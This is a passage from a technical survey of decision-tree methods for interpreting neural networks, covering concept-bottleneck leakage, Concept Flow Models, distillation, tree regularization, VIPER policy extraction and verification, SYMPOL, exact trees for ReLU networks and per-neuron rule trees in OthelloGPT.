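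With a minimum of 30, leaky splits returned, and they made little medical sense. Under one split, patients were more likely to live if the predictor was over 90 per cent confident that their kidney failure was severe. Ragkousis and Parbhoo take such rules as a sign of noisy concept records, but the rules can also arise by chance in small groups.

### What the concepts cost and what the tree costs

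The full digit task has ten digits and six shape measurements. The bird task has 200 species and 112 concepts, of which Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept 45 to imitate an incomplete list. The table shows percentages of correct answers. The logic network is Entropy-Net, a neural network that also produces logical formulas to explain its answers.

| Final step and its inputs | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
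|---|---|---|---|
| Black box without concepts | 99.99 | 84.35 | 92.74 |
| Logic network, hard concepts | 46.31 | 56.07 | 82.65 |
| Tree, hard concepts | 47.20 | 46.51 | 81.65 |
| Tree, hard concepts, leaves extended with probabilities | 49.62 | 47.39 | 82.05 |
| Tree, probabilities throughout (sequential) | 48.42 | 55.59 | 83.05 |
| Logic network, probabilities (sequential) | 52.26 | 65.23 | 83.34 |
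| Logic network, joint training with λ = 0.1 | 98.17 | 72.26 | 83.74 |

On the bird data, the score falls 37.8 points from the black box to the tree on hard concepts. The logic network, which scores 56.07, reads the same hard concepts as the tree. By this comparison, the concepts account for 28.3 points of the loss (84.35 − 56.07) and the tree accounts for 9.6 (56.07 − 46.51).

How the loss divides between the concepts and the tree depends on the comparison. If the logic network takes probabilities as input, it is only 19.1 points behind the black box, and rounding loses another 9.2. If joint training is the reference, the concepts account for a loss of 12.1 points, and the jointly trained tree, at 56.55 per cent, is 15.7 points behind the logic network. That tree can use probabilities only at the ends of its paths, so the 15.7 points partly reflect this restriction. A better classifier than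 the logic network might also score higher with the 45 hard concepts, in which case part of the 28.3 points would be attributed to the tree instead of the concepts.

The accuracy loss attributed to the concepts has at least two causes: the list is incomplete, and the predictor makes mistakes. Parisini and colleagues gave a small network the true values of 22 of the 112 bird concepts, and it identified 83.6 per cent of the birds. Their 22 concepts aren't a sample of Ragkousis and Parbhoo's 45, but the result suggests that missing concepts alone need not lower accuracy by 28 points.

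Mistakes do particular harm in a hard tree, because one wrong value on the path sends the bird down the wrong branch. The concept predictor gets 94.82 per cent of individual concepts right. A balanced tree needs eight splits to separate 200 species, and if the mistakes were independent, all eight values would be right for only about 65 per cent of birds. A model that combines evidence from many concepts can still identify the species correctly when one of them is wrong.

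In the other two tasks, the tree itself causes little or no loss. In intensive care, the predictor gets 98.67 per cent of concepts right and the tree is one point behind the logic network, so most of the 11-point loss comes from what the organ scores leave out. On the digits, the tree beats the logic network by 0.9 points when both read hard concepts.

Leakage is also clearest on the digits, where nearly all the advantage of joint training came from information that the concepts don't contain. With six coarse measurements of shape as hard concepts, a model identifies fewer than half the digits. The jointly trained logic network gets 98.17 per cent right from values with the same names, but its concept accuracy falls from 89.94 to 83.38 per cent. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo raise λ to 100, concept accuracy rises to 90.58 per cent and digit accuracy falls to 56.07 per cent.

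Extending the leaves recovers little of the lost accuracy. On the bird data, it adds 0.9 points to the hard tree, compared with 9.1 for a tree that reads probabilities from the root. Keeping leakage out of the upper splits therefore gives up most of the accuracy that leakage would add.

The trees can also become too large to take in. When each leaf must hold at least 150 digits, the extended tree has 147 nodes and is 49.6 per cent accurate. Lowering the minimum to 20 gives 795 nodes and 55.1 per cent accuracy, and lowering it to 5 gives 2,455 nodes with hardly any further gain. Ragkousis and Parbhoo recommend studying individual paths when the merged tree is too large to understand as a whole.

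### Perfect fidelity, whatever the concepts mean

Ragkousis and Parbhoo report 100 per cent fidelity for all their trees, but only 77.81 per cent on the digits, 56.11 per cent in intensive care and 46.87 per cent on the birds for the sequential logic network. The logic network's formulas are separate from the calculation that produces its answers. When concepts are missing, one case may satisfy the formulas for several classes, and the formulas then don't match the network's answer.

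A tree needs no separate formulas to explain its answer, because the path it follows is the calculation. The explanation and the answer must therefore agree 100 per cent of the time. This is an advantage over the logic network, since nothing is lost between T and the explanation of T. But the agreement would still be 100 per cent if someone swapped the labels "hooked beak" and "white belly", or if joint training had turned "length" into a code for the digit 8, so it doesn't show whether the concepts mean what their names suggest.

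Rounding limits each concept to a single yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that training a value to predict a concept doesn't by itself keep other information out of it, and describes hard (rounded) concepts as an ad hoc way of restricting the flow of information. Rounding also doesn't guarantee that the front end used the beak to predict its shape.

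### Scores for leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's measure needs their particular tree. Parisini and colleagues propose two scores that work for other concept bottleneck models. Their concepts-task leakage score asks how much more the predicted value of concept i reveals about the answer than the true value does:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. If the answer has an entropy of 1 bit, the true concept carries 0.2 bits about it, and the predicted value carries 0.5 bits, the score is (0.5 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.3. The model's overall score is the average over all concepts. A second score, for interconcept leakage, compares pairs of concepts in a similar way. For example, it is positive when the predicted values for "long beak" and "black wing" share more information than the true values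 do.

The concepts-task score is related to the conditional definition. For a single concept, the rules of mutual information give

I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y) = I(y; ĉ_i | c_i) − I(y; c_i | ĉ_i).

The first term on the right is leakage as Ragkousis and Parbhoo define it, and the second is information in the true concept that the prediction has lost. The score can therefore understate leakage when the front end predicts concepts badly. For example, a value that leaks 0.3 bits about the answer but loses 0.3 bits of the concept's own information would score zero.

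Parisini and colleagues test the leakage scores against interventions. They replace all the predicted concepts with true ones and measure how far the model's accuracy then falls below that of a final step trained on true concepts from the start. Two of their models had concept and answer accuracies of 1.000, rounded to three decimal places. After the replacement, one had no shortfall and the other was 67 percentage points short. The leakage scores distinguished the two models.

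Across eight test settings, the correlation between the concepts-task score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84, with birds at 0.72. The score is therefore a useful but loose guide to how a model will respond to corrections. For models with hard concepts, both scores stayed close to zero, as they should.

The experiments also suggest what causes leakage. Raising λ reduced it, but never to zero in models that pass on probabilities. Removing concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and giving the model a final step too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. That simple final step was a linear layer, and Parisini and colleagues didn't test trees. A small soft tree trained jointly with its front end could plausibly have the same effect, because training can reward the front end for encoding what the tree can't express. A tree grown afterwards on a frozen front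 end can exploit existing leakage but can't increase it.

Parisini and colleagues advise designers to start by training several kinds of final step on the true concepts. If even a complex one does badly, the concepts are insufficient. If no further concept labels are available, they conclude that the task isn't suited to this approach.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four designs, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck model had a concepts-task score of 0.0523, and a probabilistic version had the highest, 0.1084. A design that predicts the answer directly from the image had the lowest, 0.0017, because its answer didn't depend on its concept values.

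### The case for tolerating some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the assumption that leakage is always harmful. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If the list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model without leakage will have trouble recognising reptiles. It also can't fully explain its predictions, because the concepts that would explain them are missing. He calls leakage benign when the model stays accurate and still responds properly to interventions, and proposes training models to perform well when a person has supplied all the concepts.

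Espinosa Zarlenga is right that banning leakage doesn't complete the list of concepts. But people usually choose a tree so that a reader can reconstruct how the model reached its answer, and that ability is different from accuracy or a good response to corrections. He accepts that a reader can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that incomplete concepts cause the same problem without leakage. In a tree on hard concepts, though, the path fully explains the step from concepts to answer, even when the answer is wrong. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's extended tree is a compromise that allows leakage but marks the splits that use it. They suggest that users who want the most reliable explanation stop at the hard tree, and those who want more accuracy continue into the extension.

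### Concept Flow Models

The woodpecker tree depends on concept labels that people supplied for the training photographs. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) avoid the need for these labels by using CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Matching images and captions get similar embeddings. Any phrase can then serve as a concept, and its value for a photograph is the similarity between the phrase's embedding and the photograph's.

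Wang and Paschke build the tree by averaging the image embeddings of each class and clustering the averages, much as Wan and colleagues cluster the weights of a final layer. They prune weakly separated nodes, leaving four internal nodes in their main comparisons. A language model names the groups and generates phrases that describe each class, such as "whisker pads" for cats. At each node, a regression selects the phrases that best separate the classes, with a penalty on unneeded ones.

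A photograph's similarities to a node's phrases form a list s. Each branch j has its own learned weights w_j, and its probability is

p_j = exp(w_j · s / τ) / (sum of the same expression over all branches),

where τ is a learned number that makes the choice sharper or softer. Multiplying the probabilities along a path, and then by a learned correction for the class, gives the score of a leaf. The highest score wins. This is a soft oblique tree, like the neural-backed tree, but its weighted sums run over similarities to phrases instead of unnamed features. CLIP itself stays frozen during training.

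An ordinary, flat model of this kind feeds all its phrases into one linear layer, so it may classify a cat partly by its similarity to "vehicle body paint", a phrase that Wang and Paschke found among the top concepts for one cat. In their tree, such phrases belong to the vehicle node, which isn't on the path to "cat".

The tree matches flat models in accuracy while using fewer phrases. On CIFAR-10, with 60 phrases in total, it gets 91.59 per cent right and uses about 7 phrases per class. LaBo, a flat model whose phrases also come from a language model, gets 90.93 per cent right and uses about 58 per class. When Wang and Paschke limited the tree and another flat model to three phrases per class, the tree was 6.2 points more accurate. But for the 200 bird species, the tree still uses about 109 phrases per class, which is a lot to read.

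The tree structure itself barely lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a tree that works directly on the embeddings, without the phrases, gets 94.67 per cent, against 94.75 for a plain linear layer. On the birds, it gets 72.14 per cent, and adding the phrases lowers this to 65.79 because the information must pass through a limited number of concepts.

### Random words as concepts

If a model depends on the meaning of its concepts, it should do badly when the concepts are meaningless. Wang and Paschke tested this by replacing each phrase with one to five random words from an English dictionary. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last column gives the results for a linear layer that reads the embeddings directly.

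| Data | Flat, relevant phrases (LaBo) | Flat, random words | Tree, relevant phrases | Tree, random words | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.93 | 89.20 | 91.59 | 76.46 | 94.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.98 | 68.50 | 72.29 | 62.00 | 77.53 |
| Birds | 65.13 | 52.23 | 65.68 | 47.08 | 71.68 |
| TinyImageNet | 69.86 | 68.78 | 70.79 | 64.89 | 75.25 |
| ImageNet | 72.86 | 72.82 | 72.88 | 69.61 | 73.03 |

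On ImageNet, the flat model does as well with random words as with relevant phrases. This happens because CLIP describes a photograph with 512 numbers and computes the photograph's similarity to any phrase as a weighted sum of those numbers. Given 512 sufficiently different phrases on any subject, a linear layer can recover the original numbers, just as 512 independent equations determine 512 unknowns. The ImageNet models have 1,000 phrases, so the supposed bottleneck doesn't restrict the information that passes through it. A list of the concepts behind an answer looks like an explanation, but replacing them with random words wouldn't affect the accuracy.

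Random words lower the tree's accuracy more than the flat model's, mainly because the tree divides a fixed number of phrases among its nodes. With 64 random phrases in total on CIFAR-10, the flat model gets 89.78 per cent and the tree 75.95. When every node has its own 64, the tree reaches 88.94 per cent, nearly matching the flat model. With 60 random phrases in total, a tree with one internal node gets 88.41 per cent, one with four gets 71.86, and one with nine gets 54.05. The protection against leakage therefore comes from having few phrases at each node, and adding phrases to gain accuracy will weaken it. The ImageNet tree, with 1,000 phrases over five nodes, loses only 3.3 points when the words are random.

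Wang and Paschke interpret the drop in the tree's accuracy with random words as evidence that it relies on meaning. Part of the drop may instead come from selection, because they choose relevant phrases that separate the classes well but draw the random words without this selection. When they picked relevant phrases at random in a separate experiment, the tree's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.25 per cent, compared with 92.26 for selected phrases and 76.46 for random words. Relevance therefore adds about 5 points and selection about 11. On the birds, accuracy was 47.08 per cent with random words, 57.54 with randomly picked relevant phrases and 65.79 with selected ones, so relevance adds about 10 points and selection about 8. A fairer test would apply the same selection to a large pool of random words.

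The tree's paths can still warn a reader of possible mistakes. When the tree wrongly labelled one photograph "reel", it gave the second branch on the path a probability of only 69 per cent, while the branches on three correct paths all had at least 98 per cent.

The phrases are less dependable. The tree recognised a belted kingfisher partly by "orange streaks" that the photograph doesn't show, and a game of bowling partly by the markings on billiard balls. It also correctly classified a photograph of a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk, with a path probability of 98.77 per cent, but one of the three leading concepts at the tree's first split was "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that the word "clean" in the lift's name was responsible.

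## Can a tree take over the decisions of a trained network?

Neural-backed trees and concept trees both rely on a network to compute their inputs. Engineers can instead use a network only during training and then have a tree make the decisions from the original inputs. If those inputs are named measurements and the tree is small, a reader can follow the whole calculation. However, a small tree may make worse decisions than the network it replaces.

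### Training a tree on a network's answers

Frosst and Hinton measured how much a neural network's predictions help in training a tree to classify handwritten digits. A soft tree of depth 8, trained on the correct labels alone, classified at most 94.45 per cent of the test digits correctly, while the network got 99.21 per cent. When they trained the tree on a blend of the labels and the network's predicted probabilities, it reached 96.76 per cent, about halfway between those scores. That tree still made about four times as many mistakes as the network (3.24 per cent against 0.79).

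The network's probabilities give the tree more information than labels do. For an image labeled 3, the network might give 0.90 to 3 and 0.08 to 8, which indicates that this particular 3 looks rather like an 8. The network can also label new images without human annotators. The extra images help because few training cases reach a tree's lower splits. At depth 8, the average leaf receives one case in 256.

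The gain from distillation varies between tasks. On board positions from the game Connect Four, it raised the tree's accuracy from 78.63 to 80.60 per cent. On capital letters described by simple numerical measurements, it raised accuracy from 78.0 to 81.0 per cent. The group of networks that supplied the predictions reached 95.9 per cent on the letters, so distillation closed only about a sixth of the gap.

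### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

Distillation takes the network as it is, however complicated its behaviour. Tree regularization instead changes the network during training so that a small tree can imitate it. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, train the network to reduce

(loss on the answers) + λ × Ω(θ),

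where θ stands for all the network's weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Ω(θ) is the average path length of a tree that imitates the network. To calculate Ω, they run the network on a reference set of cases, round its predictions to yes or no, and grow an ordinary hard tree on those answers. They then count the splits that each case passes through and take the average. If 700 of 1,000 cases reach a leaf after two splits and 300 need six, Ω is 3.2.

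Wu and colleagues penalise path length instead of the total number of nodes because a person who works out one prediction by hand follows only one path. When they tried penalising the number of nodes, the results were worse.

Growing a tree involves abrupt choices, so Ω has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network, Ω̂, which takes the main network's weights as its input and estimates the path length. Its training reduces

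Σ_j (Ω(θ_j) − Ω̂(θ_j))²,

plus a small penalty on its own weights. Each θ_j is a set of weights that the main network had at some point in training, or an extra set that they generated to provide more examples. The main network can then follow the slope of Ω̂. Since its weights keep changing, Wu and colleagues discard old examples and retrain the estimator regularly. On a set of speech recordings, a training pass that includes retraining takes just under 4,000 seconds, compared with about 2,100 for an ordinary penalty. Retraining only once every 25 passes removes nearly all the extra cost.

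### Results for sepsis and HIV

Wu and colleagues tested the method on hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The network used 35 vital signs and laboratory results to predict five outcomes, including death in hospital and the need for mechanical ventilation. A second network predicted 15 outcomes for 53,236 patients with HIV.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than one who doesn't. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They compared tree-regularized networks with networks trained under standard penalties on large weights, at equal average path length. Tree regularization raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.15 on sepsis at path lengths of 20 to 30, and by 0.03 to 0.15 on one HIV outcome at lengths of 10 to 15.

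Some of this advantage is of little use to someone trying to read the tree. Wu and colleagues write that an average path of up to 10 splits may be manageable, but that one of more than 20 would be extremely hard or impossible for a person to understand. For sepsis, they found more accurate networks with average paths of 10 splits or fewer. On the speech recordings, they could shorten the average path only from 60 splits to 30 before losing too much accuracy.

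A sepsis specialist who examined the trees found the one for ventilation sensible because it tested measures of breathing. The one for death in hospital puzzled him because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. Wu and colleagues took this as a clue that the data lacked a relevant variable. But the mortality tree disagreed with the network on 19 per cent of test cases, so the network may not follow the tree's strange rules.

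Fidelity on the clinical outcomes ranged from 81 to 93 per cent. These figures can overstate how well the tree describes the network when one answer is much more common than the other, because a single leaf that always gives the common answer would also agree with the network most of the time. For the maximum dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the network gave the same answer for over 90 per cent of the training records, so the reported fidelity of 92.6 per cent is weak evidence that the tree's splits describe the network.

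A single tree may be too simple to cover every kind of patient, so Wu and colleagues also grew separate trees for groups that doctors distinguish, such as patients with low, medium and high scores for organ failure. The penalty then concentrates on the groups with the longest paths, so training does not oversimplify groups that are already simple. For the most severely ill patients, the ventilation tree had only one split, on a score for consciousness. Average fidelity over six data sets was 89 per cent.

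### Why not use the tree itself?

In tree regularization, the network still makes the decisions and the tree is a surrogate. A commenter on *one way to think about ml transparency*, a post about the method on the forum LessWrong, asked why anyone would use the network if the tree is interpretable. The post's author replied that the hope is to combine a network's performance with an understandable interpretation, but conceded that tree regularization does not achieve this.

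Wu and colleagues give a stronger reason for keeping the network. On the clinical and speech tasks, ordinary trees trained directly on the data were less accurate than their regularized networks at short path lengths.

However, any advantage that a network has over its surrogate tree must come from the cases on which they disagree. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients the network is right about 850 and the tree about 820, and that they give the same answer for 900. They are right or wrong together on those 900, so the network's lead of 30 correct answers comes entirely from the other 100 patients. The tree gives a different answer for those patients, so it doesn't explain the network's answers in the cases that justify keeping the network.

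Another commenter on *one way to think about ml transparency* asked what to do if something goes wrong in one of these cases, and the post's author had no good answer. Wu and colleagues suggest running both models and taking extra care when they differ. Disagreement is a practical warning sign, but the two models may still agree for different reasons.

Another suggestion in the same discussion was to use the tree in place of the network if it is nearly as accurate, and to treat the network as a way of training it. The tree would then be a component of the system instead of a surrogate for the network. Wu and colleagues have some evidence for this approach. When they predicted vasopressor use, trees distilled from regularized networks were more accurate than trees of the same path length grown directly on the data, especially at moderate lengths.

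### VIPER: learning from the tree's own mistakes

Imitation is harder when the tree acts as a policy, because each action affects its next input. If a tree balancing a pole pushes the wrong way, the pole may tilt further than it ever did under the network's control. A tree trained only on states that the network reached has no examples of how to recover.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that turns a network's policy into a hard tree. VIPER first runs the network and records each state with the network's action. It grows a tree on these records, lets the tree act, and records the states the tree reaches, labeling each with the action the network would have chosen there. It adds these records to the earlier ones, grows a new tree on all of them, and repeats the cycle, 80 times for the video game Pong.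 At the end it keeps the tree that performed best.

An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, already used this cycle. VIPER adds a weight for each state:

weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the network, and V(s) is the expected total reward from following the network from state s onward. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. If the pole is nearly upright and the expected rewards are 100 for pushing left and 98 for pushing right, the weight is 2. If the pole is about to fall and the rewards are 100 and 20, the weight is 80. VIPER samples its training cases in proportion to these weights, so the second state appears about 40 times as often as the first, and the tree uses more of its splits to get such states right.

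Bastani and colleagues use an artificial corridor to show why agreement with the network is a poor target for a policy. The best policy goes left along the corridor and then turns down to a large reward. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy in only one state, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. Fidelity still ranks it far above a policy that always goes right, which disagrees almost everywhere but reaches a different reward that is nearly as large.

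The table gives the sizes of VIPER's trees, counting both splits and leaves. Half-cheetah is a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards are the highest possible. For a perfect score of 21 in Atari Pong, DAGGER needed a tree with 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many as VIPER. VIPER needs only 127 nodes for a score of 20, so even with VIPER the last point requires a much larger tree.

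A tree of 769 nodes has 384 splits, far more than most people could keep in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't simulate VIPER's deep trees, even though they can always list the tests behind a single action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAGGER's, don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify, and size is less of an obstacle to that.

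### What Bastani and colleagues proved

A hard tree with single-input splits divides the possible states into boxes and assigns one action to each box. If the equations of motion are linear within each region, a question such as "can the ball ever get past the paddle?" becomes a finite set of linear inequalities. Software can then check every possible state at once, including states that never came up in testing.

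Bastani and colleagues used software to check a 31-node tree that plays a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. The tree had played perfectly in trials, but the check showed that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. They added a split at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in that region, then used the software to prove, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also removed the failure.

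The original network didn't fail in this situation. It may fail in others, but Bastani and colleagues had no way to find out. A proof about a distilled tree applies only if the tree makes the decisions, because the tree and the network can each have faults that the other lacks.

They proved less about the other tasks. They had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could only measure how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action, and they did this for five random states. Each measurement took under three seconds. A verification program called Reluplex, working on a neural network with the same inputs, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. For the cart, they used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps.

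Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a second cart controller was stable, meaning that the cart and pole settle into the desired position. Neither the network nor the tree distilled from it was stable. They got a proof only by training another tree, with a linear formula in each leaf, on a classical controller that computes its actions from a model of the physics. The proof again uses an approximation of the physics and covers only starting states close to the goal. It shows that a tree policy can be provably stable, but it doesn't show that a tree distilled from a network will be stable.

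The inputs also limit what the proofs cover. The network for Atari Pong received images, while the tree received seven numbers extracted from them, such as the position and speed of the ball. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most verification already needs a model of the world based on such features. But if the extraction step misplaces the ball, the tree will respond to the wrong position, and no check on the tree will reveal the error.

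### Training a tree by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can also train a tree without a network to imitate. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Silva, Killian and colleagues start with a soft oblique tree whose leaves hold a probability for each action. They train it by policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that led to high reward.

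The researchers chose policy gradient after studying a small problem with four positions in a row, where the best threshold for a single split is 2.5. Under Q-learning, which trains a model to estimate the reward of each action, the updates cancel out at five thresholds, so training could stop at any of the four wrong ones. Under policy gradient, the updates cancel out at only one threshold, about 2.47.

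The soft tree then has to become a hard one. At each split, Silva and colleagues keep only the input with the largest weight and divide the threshold by that weight. At each leaf, they keep only the most probable action. Suppose a split tests whether

0.6 × angle + 0.5 × speed > 0.3.

The angle has the larger weight, so the hard split becomes "angle > 0.5". For an angle of 0.4 and a speed of 0.6, the original sum is 0.54, well above 0.3, so the soft tree gives the "yes" branch the higher probability. The hard tree takes the "no" branch because 0.4 is below 0.5. Errors like this can happen at every split, and in a policy each wrong action also changes the states that follow.

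Silva and colleagues, who also tested hard trees with human users, report that their approach matched or beat a neural network on every task. Their hard trees scored up to seven times as high as trees batch-trained by an older method. Later experiments found that converting to hard trees caused much larger losses in performance.

### What the conversion to a hard tree loses

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of getting a tree policy. The paper's own method, SYMPOL, keeps the tree hard throughout training. Every split stores a score and a threshold for each input, tests only the input with the highest score, and gives an exact yes or no. To compute slopes for gradient descent, the algorithm treats the rounding steps as if they were smooth. Marton and colleagues therefore use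 and read the same tree that they trained.

During training, a neural network still estimates how much reward each state will lead to, but it doesn't choose actions. Training a hard tree this way is unstable, because a change to the top split can send many states down a different path. Marton and colleagues reduce this instability by collecting more experience before each update as training goes on, and by averaging over larger batches.

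The table shows average rewards over 25 trials, where higher is better. In CartPole the agent balances a pole, in Acrobot it swings up a jointed arm, in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft, and in Pendulum it swings a pendulum upright. The distilled tree has a depth of up to 8.

| Policy | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | −191 |
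| Tree distilled from the network | 476 | −75 | −150 | −854 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −310 |
| The same soft tree made hard | 128 | −205 | −221 | −1,343 |
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | −323 |

Converting the soft tree to a hard tree by Silva and colleagues' method cut the CartPole reward from 500 to 128 and more than quadrupled the Pendulum penalty. The hard tree that a reader would study therefore behaves very differently from the trained policy.

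Marton and colleagues say that SYMPOL loses no information between training and use. Being restricted to a hard tree can still lower its performance. In LunarLander, SYMPOL is the best of the trees but scores almost 300 points below the neural network. Marton and colleagues suggest that trees with single-input splits suit tasks with distinct categories better than tasks governed by physical relationships. In a grid world with lava to avoid, SYMPOL averaged 0.953 and the neural network 0.760.

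Its trees are also fairly small, averaging 50.5 nodes after pruning, compared with 291.6 for the distilled trees in the table. Distilled trees limited to a depth of 5 have 60.3 nodes, but they score lower in CartPole (446) and much lower in Pendulum (−1,251).

VIPER produced a perfect three-node tree for a pole-balancing task similar to the one on which the distilled tree scored 476, but the tasks differ, and Marton and colleagues used a simpler distillation algorithm. They report that it performs about as well as VIPER when the trees are small, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats this finding. A small distilled tree can be perfect on one version of a task and fall short on another, so someone has to measure its reward on each version.

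Marton and colleagues describe a case where reading an agent's tree exposed a problem that was not apparent from its rewards. They trained the agent to cross a room to a goal while avoiding lava. The goal was always in the same corner, and the agent reached it consistently. But its tree showed that it had learned to follow the wall by keeping an empty square on its left, and not to step into lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural networks trained on the same task failed in the same way, but this would not have been obvious beforehand from their weights. After retraining with random positions, the agent solved the new rooms, and its tree now included tests for the goal.

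This worked because the tree was small, chose the agent's actions itself, and had readable inputs. Its splits depended on which object was on a particular square near the agent.

### An exact tree for a ReLU network

A tree can exactly reproduce the output of a ReLU network, a common type of neural network, without any training of its own. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network calculates a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then passes the result on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of "on" (positive) and "off" units, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, so the output is a single linear formula in the original inputs.

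Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),
output = 2h₁ − 3h₂.

An equivalent tree tests whether each unit is on and has a formula in each leaf.

| Is x₁ + x₂ > 1? | Is x₁ > x₂? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −x₁ + 5x₂ − 2 |
| Yes | No | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
| No | Yes | −3x₁ + 3x₂ |
| No | No | 0 |

Further layers work the same way, except that a unit's test depends on the path, so the same unit can produce different splits in different parts of the tree. Suppose a unit in the next layer is on when h₁ + h₂ > 1. If both earlier units are on, this simplifies to x₁ > 1. If only h₁ is on, it becomes x₁ + x₂ > 2. If neither is on, the new unit must be off, so that path needs no split. A classifier needs extra splits at the end to find the class with the highest score.

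With n hidden units, a path can have n splits and the tree can have up to 2^n leaves. That is 1,024 leaves for 10 units and more than 10^30 for 100. Many combinations of on and off are impossible, which reduces the total. For a single layer of n units with d inputs, the number of possible combinations is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from n. For 100 units, this gives 5,051 leaves with two inputs, but about 19 trillion with ten. Networks in practical use often have thousands of units or more.

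The exact tree has 100 per cent fidelity on every possible input. It is also faithful, because its splits test the same sums that the network computes. But it only rearranges the network's arithmetic, so it can be long and hard to read. With 100 hidden units, a reader might have to work through 100 splits for one case, each testing a weighted sum that can involve every input, and then a formula at the leaf. VIPER's three-node tree for the cart is easy to read because it omits almost all of that arithmetic.

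## Can trees describe or replace parts inside a trained network?

Researchers can fit a small tree to a single neuron instead of converting the whole network into one exact tree. The small tree predicts how strongly the neuron responds to a given input, and it can replace the neuron if its predictions are good enough.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello.

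### The game and the model

Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if the new disc traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Four discs start in the centre, which leaves 60 squares to play.

OthelloGPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 25 million parameters. It learned from games of random legal moves to predict the next move, given the list of moves so far. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. Since the moves were random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. OthelloGPT comes close to this, with a legal-move accuracy of over 99 per cent.

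Earlier studies, summarised by Singh and colleagues, found that the model computes the state of the board internally. From the end of layer 4 onwards, weighted sums of its internal values show with over 99 per cent accuracy whether a square is empty or holds a disc belonging to the current player or the opponent. Later layers use this board state to predict which moves are legal.

### A tree for each neuron

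Each layer of OthelloGPT contains 2,048 neurons. Singh and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation, the number it outputs, in positions from 6,000 games. For each neuron, they then grew a regression tree, whose leaves hold numbers instead of classes, to predict the activation from the board.

Each tree can test 320 yes-or-no facts, five for each of the 64 squares: whether the square is empty, whether it is "mine", whether it is "theirs", whether the last move was played there, and whether that move flipped a disc there. The trees have a depth of 4, so each has at most 16 leaves.

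To get a readable rule, Singh and colleagues keep only the paths that end in a high activation. Each path is a list of conditions joined with AND, and the neuron's full rule joins these lists with OR. They also simplify the wording, for example by changing "E2 is not theirs and E2 is not empty" to "E2 is mine".

One example is the pattern "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine". The three squares lie next to each other on a diagonal, so a disc on C0 would trap the opponent's disc on D1. A neuron that responds to this pattern detects one reason why C0 is a legal move.

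Singh and colleagues measure how well a tree predicts its neuron by

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²,

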